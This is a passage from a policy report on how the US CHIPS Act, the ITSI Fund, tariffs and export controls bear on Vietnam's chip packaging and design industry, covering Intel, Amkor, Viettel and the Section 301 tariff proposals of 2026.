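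Huan, a Vietnamese expert at the company Matmerize, argued that this balanced foreign policy makes Vietnam a more valuable partner for the United States (*Vietnam one of most attractive destinations for leading U.S. semiconductor companies*, People's Army Newspaper, August 2026). This is true for a company looking for a second site, because Vietnam is unlikely to quarrel with any of the company's suppliers or customers. It is less true for US officials who decide which technology Vietnam can have, because a country that refuses to take sides can't promise to keep American equipment out of China's reach the way an ally can.

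### What the CHIPS Act can pay for

Congress appropriated $52.7 billion for semiconductors in the CHIPS Act, including about $39 billion for plants in the United States, $11 billion for research, $2 billion for defence and $200 million for training Americans. The remaining $500 million, less than 1% of the total, is for the ITSI Fund.

Foreign companies can apply for the manufacturing money but have to spend it on facilities in the United States, according to *Semiconductors* (2026), a report from the GAO, Congress's audit office. Intel therefore cannot collect a subsidy for its plant in Ho Chi Minh City, though Samsung can collect one for a factory in Texas. The act's tax credit for chip factories has the same limit.

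The ITSI Fund gets $100 million a year for five years. Besides chips, it covers secure telecommunications and other emerging technologies, according to a Senate Commerce Committee summary. Thomas (2023), in *State Department Rolls Out Plans for CHIPS Act Fund*, reported that the department's plans included mining, processing and recycling the minerals that chipmakers need. CSIS's *Protect, Promote, Secure* called the fund's targets ambitious and its capital relatively small.

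By September 2024 the fund had eight partner countries for its chip work: Vietnam, Costa Rica, Mexico, Panama, Indonesia, the Philippines, Kenya and India. If the State Department spent a full year of the fund's money on chips and divided it equally among them, each would get $12.5 million, less than a fifth of what the Da Nang start-up VSAP LAB has raised for one small packaging plant. The real amounts are almost certainly lower. Such sums can pay for studies, courses and advice on regulation, but not for factory equipment.

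### The OECD review

The State Department assigned the review of Vietnam's industry to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy. The department had already announced in *International Engagement Project Under the CHIPS Act* (2023) that ITSI money would support the OECD's work on chips in 2023 and 2024.

In January 2024, Jose Fernandez, then the State Department's top economic official, said the United States would allocate funds the following month based on recommendations from an OECD review, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam to benefit from CHIPS Act, says US official*. For the review, the OECD was asking companies what Vietnam needed, such as training.

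The OECD was due to release its review of Vietnam, along with several others, by the end of March 2025, according to Brookings' *Building a long-term North American semiconductor ecosystem*. The OECD has since published *Promoting the Growth of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in the Philippines* and *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Panama*. A review of Mexico followed in February 2026, according to pranaykotas's list of these reports in *OECD Semiconductor Watch*. The Vietnam review does not seem to have come out.

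The review is also unlikely to have shaped the first big grant. The OECD began its Panama project in November 2023 and sent a fact-finding mission in March 2024. If its work on Vietnam followed a similar timetable, it could have offered only preliminary advice by February 2024, when the State Department awarded the training money.

The missing OECD report is a loss because most public information about Vietnam's industry comes from officials and companies with an interest in promoting it. The OECD's other reviews combine economic data with interviews inside and outside government, and a similar study of Vietnam could have tested the claims about engineers and local suppliers.

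### Training through Arizona State University

The February 2024 grant was a $13.8 million agreement with Arizona State University, according to Viet My (2026). It covers packaging and testing in partner countries in the Americas and the Indo-Pacific, and the State Department has not published a share for Vietnam. An equal split among the seven partners other than Kenya would give each just under $2 million.

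Arizona State University began its work in Hanoi in September 2024 with three days of sessions on training and public policy, according to The Investor's *Vietnam among eight ‘strategic’ countries to join US semiconductor workforce development initiative*. The university's *Vietnam primed to welcome global semiconductor, AI firms* describes a plan to train more than 4,000 engineers in packaging and testing in 2025. There appears to be no public count of the people trained.

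If Vietnam's share was about $2 million, the plan allowed roughly $500 for each of 4,000 engineers. That could pay for an online course or a few days of teaching, but not for months in a laboratory. Such courses may be useful to people who already work in electronics, but they would not by themselves bring Vietnam 4,000 closer to its target of 50,000 engineers, because some participants would already count toward the target and others would need much more training to qualify.

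US money also went to Fulbright University Vietnam, a private, American-backed university in Ho Chi Minh City. It paid for a study of the chip workforce and for ten lecturers from five Vietnamese institutions to travel to Taiwan in December 2024 to practise packaging and testing on advanced equipment, according to The World and Vietnam Report (2025). Ten is a tiny fraction of the 1,300 lecturers the government wants to train. Still, training them was probably a better use of a small budget than thousands of short courses, because each lecturer can teach hundreds of students.

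President Donald Trump froze most foreign aid in January 2025, and by July his administration had closed USAID, the main US aid agency, which was supposed to help coordinate the ITSI Fund. The fund had some protection because Congress had appropriated its money in advance and the State Department controlled it. But the freeze also covered State Department aid, and it is unclear how much this disrupted the work in Vietnam.

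Huan still described ITSI as a working programme in August 2026 but gave no figures. VietNamNet's *US semiconductor push offers Vietnam opportunities, policy challenges* also counts Vietnam among the fund's main beneficiaries and cites the $13.8 million grant, which was never for Vietnam alone. So the partnership still exists in name. No figure for the fund's spending in Vietnam, before or after the cuts, seems to be public.

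### The awards to Intel and Amkor

The CHIPS Act also funds US projects by two of Vietnam's largest chip investors. In November 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion for projects in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. The New Mexico site does advanced packaging. A month later the department awarded Amkor up to $407 million for a packaging and testing plant in Peoria, Arizona. Together these awards could be worth more than 16 times the entire ITSI Fund.

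In August 2025, the Trump administration rewrote Intel's award, took a stake of about 10% in the company, and dropped the remaining construction and production milestones. According to GAO, Intel's six projects will now count as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel still has to spend the money in the United States, but the government has given up much of its power to require a particular plant by a particular date.

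The State Department argues that the CHIPS Act helps Vietnam because new American fabs will need more packaging in Asia. A 2024 notice inviting bids for a grant in Vietnam, reposted by fundsforNGOs, gave the aim as adding packaging capacity abroad in ways that benefit the new US fabs. The awards fit this argument. Of the 49 projects Commerce had funded by July 2026, GAO counted 33 that make chips and only nine that package or test them. Intel already sends silicon made in Arizona to Ho Chi Minh City.

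A subsidy for a fab in Arizona mostly changes where Intel makes its wafers. The number of processors Intel needs to package depends on how many it can sell. If a wafer from Arizona replaces one from Ireland or Taiwan, Intel's packaging workers in Ho Chi Minh City have the same amount of work. Vietnam gains only if the subsidised fabs make Intel more competitive, or if new customers bring it work that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

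The ITSI partnership also doesn't seem to determine where companies put their plants. Intel is moving its packaging and testing from Costa Rica, which was also one of the eight partner countries, to Vietnam and Malaysia. Malaysia was not a partner. Intel was cutting costs and already had large sites in both Vietnam and Malaysia.

The opposite argument is that Washington is paying the same companies to package chips in the United States. This is clearly true of Amkor, whose Arizona project is far larger than its plant in Bac Ninh. The Commerce Department also awarded SK Hynix up to $458 million for a plant in Indiana to package high-bandwidth memory, while Hana Micron packages SK Hynix's older memory in Vietnam.

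There is little sign that these projects have taken work away from Vietnam. Amkor sped up its investment in Bac Ninh in 2024, the year it won the award. The American plants are mainly for AI processors and other expensive chips, which Vietnam was not packaging in volume. They are more likely to affect Vietnam later, when it tries to move into that work and has to compete with subsidised plants close to the fabs.

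The US Commerce Department has cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the CHIPS Act's $11 billion for research, and has cancelled or paused the awards in its packaging research programme. The Government Accountability Office warned that without a detailed plan the United States could remain reliant on other countries. Taiwan and South Korea, which already have the most advanced packaging, are more likely to benefit than Vietnam.

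The CHIPS Act's most useful provision for Vietnam may be its restriction on expansion in China. Companies that accept the act's manufacturing subsidies face limits for ten years on expanding chip production there, including packaging, but not in Vietnam. Intel and Amkor both have plants in China, so the rule gives them another reason to put new capacity elsewhere, although tariffs and pressure from customers probably matter more.

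### Chip cooperation in 2026

Since 2025 companies, universities and trade negotiators have done most of the visible work, and they have not needed ITSI money for it. John Neuffer, who heads the US Semiconductor Industry Association, visited Hanoi for a chip conference in January 2026. Qualcomm and Marvell had both expanded their research and design work in Vietnam over the previous year, according to WTO Center's *US easing curbs opens new chapter for Viet Nam’s chip industry* (2026).

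On 20 February Trump said he would have Vietnam removed from a list that restricts its access to advanced American technology. Sujai Shivakumar of CSIS saw this as a sign that Vietnam was moving from assembly towards manufacturing and design, but a promise about export rules is weak evidence of that shift. Easier access to American tools and software would help Viettel and local designers, though they would still have to pay for them and find customers.

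In March ASU signed a five-year memorandum with the city of Hanoi. Plans include a technician training centre, help with curricula and a new university at the Hoa Lac high-tech park, where Viettel is building its fab (Arizona State University, 2026). A private company, Cintana Education, would run the university. The memorandum is non-binding and creates no financial obligations, and each project will need its own agreement. The plans could eventually do more for Vietnam than the ITSI courses, but they will need funding from elsewhere.

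The two governments are negotiating a trade agreement, which matters more to the chip plants than the remaining aid. The Commerce Department's CHIPS Act appropriations were due to expire at the end of September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. The ITSI Fund's last annual instalment is for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

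## US tariffs and export controls that bear on Vietnam

Chips packaged in Vietnam probably enter the United States duty-free for now. The US charges a 12.5% tariff on many other Vietnamese goods, and the Trump administration has proposed raising that to as much as 35%, with a decision due by 11 March 2027. US export rules also put Vietnam in the same group as China and Russia for some advanced technology, which matters most for AI chips and Viettel's fab.

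### From 20% to 12.5%

In April 2025 President Trump announced a 46% tariff on Vietnamese goods, one of the highest rates for any country, then suspended it to allow talks. In July he set the rate at 20%, with 40% for goods from other countries shipped through Vietnam. Chips, computers and smartphones were exempt, so Vietnam's chip packaging plants largely avoided the tariffs.

Trump had based these duties on a law for national emergencies. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* the Supreme Court ruled that the law does not authorise tariffs, as EY (2026) reported on 20 February. A temporary duty, limited by law to 150 days, replaced them while the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) prepared new duties under Section 301, which allows duties on a country after an investigation finds its trade practices unfair.

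USTR said its Section 301 investigations would deal with issues "at the heart of the President's reciprocal tariff program" (Thompson Hine, *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations*, 2026). Many economists think the aim is to restore at least the old tariff levels (AsiaOne, *Tesla, Samsung oppose new US tariffs on Vietnam as probe deadline nears*, 2026). If they are right, Vietnam has little chance of avoiding new duties by winning the argument about its trade practices.

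On 24 July 2026 USTR imposed an extra duty of 10% or 12.5% on goods from 60 economies that it judged were doing too little to stop imports made with forced labour. Vietnam got the higher rate, along with 37 other countries and territories. USTR's complaint was about goods Vietnam imports from third countries. Vietnam Briefing's *US Section 301 Forced Labor Investigation* points out that USTR did not accuse Vietnam of systematically using forced labour itself. Vietnam banned imports made with forced labour on 22 July, two days before the duty took effect, but its rate was still 12.5%.

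The 12.5% Section 301 tariff has large exemptions, although news reports often call it a general tariff. It applies to about 37% of Vietnam's exports to the United States, according to the Vietnamese Ministry of Industry and Trade's *U.S. trade representative issues final determination in Section 301 investigation*. The average across all of those exports, including exempt goods, is therefore about 4.6%. Electronics are Vietnam's largest export to the United States, so the low share of exports covered suggests that many electronics are exempt.

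### The proposal of November 2026

On 25 November USTR (2026) found that policies in 14 economies burden American commerce and lead to excess manufacturing capacity, which roughly means factories that make more than demand justifies. Vietnam faces the highest ceiling on the proposed duties. The table gives the rates listed in Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026).

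| Economy | Proposed ceiling | Ceiling with a new trade agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vietnam | 35% | 20% |
| India | 25% | 17% |
| Singapore | 20% | 10% |
| China | 20% | None proposed |
| Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Cambodia, Bangladesh | 18% | None proposed |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland | 15% | None proposed |

Even with an agreement, Vietnam's tariff ceiling would be two percentage points higher than that of Malaysia, its closest rival for packaging work, though lower wages could easily offset the difference. Without an agreement, the gap would be 17 points, and companies whose products aren't exempt would have a good reason to choose Malaysia.

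The 35% rate is "net of existing Section 301 duties", according to Tuoi Tre News' *Vietnam seeks talks to lower proposed US tariffs under Section 301 investigation* (2026). This most likely means that a product now charged 12.5% would be charged up to 22.5 percentage points more, for a total of 35% rather than 47.5%. The final notice will have to specify how the duties combine.

Written comments and requests to speak are due by 5 January 2027, and hearings begin on 25 January. Vietnam's trade ministry expects a decision between February and 11 March, according to VietNamNet's *US proposes additional tariffs of up to 35% on Vietnamese goods* (2026). The March date is one year after the investigation opened, which is the usual limit under Section 301. USTR has not given a date for its decision.

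In response, Vietnam plans to contest the findings in writing and at the hearings, and it is trying to finish the trade agreement that would bring the 20% ceiling. Deputy Trade Minister Luong Hoang Thai said that Vietnam had offered commitments "at the highest possible level", equal to or beyond those in its existing free trade agreements, according to VietNamNet's *Vietnam offers unprecedented commitments in US trade talks* (2026). That is an odd thing to announce during a negotiation, because it leaves Vietnam little more to offer if the United States asks for more.

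On 21 November the government also adopted a plan for managing trade surpluses until 2030, which covers excess capacity, tariff evasion and false claims of origin. Vietnam's goods surplus with the United States will be hard to shrink. Exports to the United States rose by 42% in the first eight months of 2026, and the surplus went from the fourth largest of any country at the end of 2025 to the largest, ahead of China's and Mexico's.

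The favorable outcome for Vietnam is a tariff ceiling of 20%, the same rate the Supreme Court struck down and 7.5 percentage points above the current rate on many Vietnamese goods.

Gundermann (2026), in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings*, argued that the duties would hurt American efforts to reduce global excess capacity. The charge of overcapacity seems weak for chips and is much easier to make against steel and solar panels. Intel's plant packages what Intel expects to sell, and contractors such as Amkor and Hana Micron package what customers order.

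### The intellectual property inquiry

A separate investigation could add another duty. USTR (2026) named Vietnam a "priority foreign country" for failing to protect intellectual property. This is the most serious label on the US watchlist, and no country had received it for 13 years. USTR moved the deadline for finishing the investigation from the end of November 2026 to 28 February 2027, citing "complex or complicated issues", according to The Nation Thailand's *US extends Vietnam intellectual property inquiry to February 2027* (2026). It is unclear whether a duty would cover all goods or only some industries.

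Tesla and Samsung both opposed new tariffs in this inquiry. Tesla argued that American manufacturers cannot buy some advanced components and precision equipment at home. Samsung's American subsidiary pointed out that Vietnam makes a significant share of the phones and network equipment that Samsung sells in the United States. Samsung has invested about $25 billion in Vietnam, more than any other foreign company. Retailers and makers of shoes, clothes, bicycles and game consoles also opposed new tariffs.

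American producers of steel, seafood, plywood, solar panels and wood products asked for duties. USTR said on 2 December that trade and industry groups also supported its excess capacity proposal, according to EconoTimes' *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production* (2026). None of the industries that AsiaOne lists as wanting duties makes chips, which is mildly reassuring for Vietnam's packaging plants because the pressure for tariffs comes from companies that do not compete with them.

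Software, film and music groups want Vietnam to act against piracy. The Business Software Alliance, which represents Microsoft and IBM among others, said, based on a 2017 survey, that about three-quarters of the software on personal computers in Vietnam was unlicensed. The share may have changed a lot since then. The complaint matters for the chip strategy because a company will hesitate to send its designs to a country where it doubts the courts would protect them.

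### The duty on chips

The United States taxes some chips separately under Section 232, which allows duties on a class of goods for national security reasons. Since January 2026, it has charged a 25% duty on certain advanced chips from any country. The duty applies to three tariff subheadings for data-processing machines and their parts, and only where the logic chips fall within set ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). These ranges cover AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, but exclude laptop processors.

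Even AI accelerators often avoid the tariff, because it exempts repairs, research, startups, the public sector, consumer electronics, civil industrial uses and American data centres. The data-centre exemption is the most valuable. Because of it, computer processing units worth $143.2 billion entered the United States largely tariff-free in the first half of 2026, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*.

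This duty should apply to very little of what Vietnam packages. Intel's laptop processors are outside its range. The server processors that Intel is moving from Costa Rica are probably outside it too, because they are far slower at AI calculations than the chips it covers. Most of them would go to data centres anyway.

A broader duty would be a bigger problem. The Commerce Department was supposed to report by 1 July on whether to keep the data-centre exemption, but had published nothing by 27 August. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a broad semiconductor tariff that would exempt companies committed to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. No such tariff appears to have followed by early December.

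If the duty is imposed, the harm to Vietnam will depend on the terms of the exemption. Intel, Amkor, Samsung and SK Hynix would have a strong case for relief because they all have large projects in the United States, while a Vietnamese design company would have no case. The duty could therefore spare the foreign-owned plants but close the US market to the local firms that the strategy is meant to create. An exemption might also cover only as many chips as a company makes in the United States, in which case Intel would have to choose which of its imports to exempt.

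### When a chip counts as Vietnamese

Section 301 duties depend on a product's country of origin. When a chip has been processed in several countries, US customs assigns its origin to the country where the last "substantial transformation" took place. This is the last step that turned the inputs into a new product with a different name, character or use. Packaging generally counts because it turns a bare piece of silicon into a component that a manufacturer can mount on a circuit board. Testing alone doesn't count, so a chip that FPT only tests in Bac Ninh would keep the origin it had when it arrived.

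A processor that Intel makes in Arizona and packages in Ho Chi Minh City might be worth $100 when it returns to the United States, including $10 added in Vietnam. Customs treats all $100 as Vietnamese. If the chip were not exempt, a 12.5% duty would cost $12.50, more than the value added in Vietnam, and a 35% duty would cost $35. Most of the duty would fall on the value of American silicon. US law sometimes lets importers deduct the value of American parts before duty is calculated, but not the value of parts that TSMC makes in Taiwan.

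The same rule gives Vietnam an advantage over China. The United States charges a 50% duty on chips from China under an older Section 301 case (EY, 2025). If Hana Micron or Amkor packages a $100 chip in China and a customer ships it to the United States, the duty is $50, but it is probably zero if the company packages the chip in Vietnam. This difference is a much larger incentive than any tax break in Vietnam's laws, at least for chips that go directly to American buyers.

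Vietnam depends on a US customs practice, which the United States could change, of treating a chip as a product of the country where it was packaged. China's chip industry association announced a different rule in April 2025, under which a chip comes from the country where its wafer was made. An Intel processor packaged in Ho Chi Minh City can therefore count as Vietnamese when imported into the United States and as American when imported into China. If US officials adopted the Chinese rule, a chip made in China and packaged in Vietnam would owe the 50% US tariff on Chinese chips.

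The list attached to the November proposal determines whether chips are exempt. USTR proposes to exempt 2,121 product codes, and the trade ministry names tea and coffee among the products that could qualify. For computers and electronics that already face Section 232 duties or investigations, the ministry says only that the new duty would require "separate consideration".

South Korea's notice is clearer. It excludes goods covered by Section 232, including semiconductors, and its annex exempts IT devices, as 안 (2026) reported in Korea's *Electronic Times*. Vietnam's list is probably similar, though each economy has its own notice and China's is structured differently. If the Section 232 exemption covers only chips actually charged the 25% duty, an ordinary laptop processor would be exempt only if its code were on the exempt list.

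For example, a US company might import an electronic device with an import value of $200, assembled in Vietnam from parts made in several countries. Customs assesses the finished device, so the importer owes no separate duty on the chips inside. If the device is exempt, the new duty is zero. If it isn't, the importer pays $25 today at 12.5%, and would pay $40 at 20% or $70 at 35%. The ceilings take account of the existing duty, so the increase would be at most $45. The duty on the same device from Malaysia would be at most $36.

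The assembly also has to be substantial. If a factory in Vietnam only screws together a kit of Chinese parts, US customs may still treat the device as Chinese.

Duties on devices could affect the chip plants indirectly. If they led Samsung to move phone production out of northern Vietnam, Hana Micron could ship its memory to factories elsewhere, but it would lose the benefit of a nearby customer.

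### Vietnam's place in the US export rules

Tariffs affect what Vietnam can sell to the United States, while export controls affect what it can buy. The Commerce Department sorts countries into groups, and whether a seller needs a licence depends on the product's technical category and its destination. Vietnam is in group D:1, for national security concerns, and D:3, for concerns about chemical and biological weapons. China and Russia are also in D:1, but Malaysia is not. The United States still lists Vietnam in both groups, although Vietnam gave it its highest diplomatic rank in 2023.

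A Commerce Department rule of October 2023 requires a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to Vietnam and other countries in group D:1, apart from a few close partners. The rule treats Vietnam much better than China. Officials are supposed to lean towards approving sales to countries in Vietnam's position, unless the buyer has a Chinese parent company. But an application takes time and can fail, and a cloud company choosing between Vietnam and Malaysia may not want to wait.

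The strictest US limits on chipmaking tools apply to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The United States lifted its embargo on Vietnam in 2016, but many advanced tools still need a licence for export to any country in group D:1, which includes Vietnam. Viettel's planned process, at about 32 nanometres, is old enough that some of its equipment should be uncontrolled, but probably not all of it. Viettel also belongs to Vietnam's defence ministry, and US officials consider possible military uses when they review licence applications, so a civilian company might get the same order approved more easily.

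Export controls have affected packaging much less. Intel has run its plant in Vietnam since 2010 with the country in US export-control group D:1, and has recently brought its EMIB packaging technique there. The rules create some compliance work, because showing controlled technology to a Vietnamese engineer can count as an export to Vietnam, even if the engineer is in Arizona.

Since January 2025, the Commerce Department has presumed that logic chips made with advanced processes are controlled AI chips. One way to rebut this presumption is for an approved packaging company to confirm that the chips have too few transistors to be controlled. A newer packaging company such as the start-up VSAP LAB would probably need that approval before many foreign designers would send it advanced chips.

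### Trump's promise

In February 2026, Trump reportedly promised To Lam, general secretary of Vietnam's Communist Party, that he would take Vietnam off the restricted list. Vietnam, which usually describes the list as groups D:1 to D:3, had been asking for this for years.

The Commerce Department has to amend its regulations before a president's promise can change the export-control country groups, and it is unclear whether it has done so. Until it does, a company selling to Vietnam needs the same licences as before. Any delay may be connected to the trade talks, though this is a guess, because removal from the list is one of the few things the United States can offer Vietnam without lowering a tariff.

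Removal would help Viettel and Vietnamese data centres most. It would not solve all of Viettel's problems, because Japan and the Netherlands license exports of their own chipmaking tools and would not have to follow the American decision. Vietnam might still not get the same treatment as Japan and South Korea, which are in group A and qualify for more exceptions.

### Goods that pass through Vietnam

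American officials worry that Chinese companies send products through Vietnam to avoid US tariffs, and that American technology sold to Vietnam will end up in China. Vietnam's November plan on trade surpluses mainly addresses the first concern.

Vietnam issued Decree 259 on strategic trade in October 2025. It sets up licensing for goods with both civilian and military uses, including those re-exported from Vietnam or only passing through it. Vietnam previously had only scattered rules on such goods, which made it harder to argue that the United States could trust it with sensitive equipment.

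The decree is useful, but a licensing system works only if customs officers can recognise a controlled chip and are willing to stop the shipment. That will take years of training and some prosecutions. Enforcement may also be politically awkward because China is Vietnam's largest supplier. A US official deciding on Vietnam's export-control country group would want to see cases in which Vietnam had blocked a sale to a Chinese buyer.

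Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting computers abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule doesn't affect the packaging of ordinary chips. But even if Vietnam left Country Group D:1, a data centre operator there would still need the Commerce Department's permission to rent a large share of its AI chips to customers in China, the nearest big market for that computing power.
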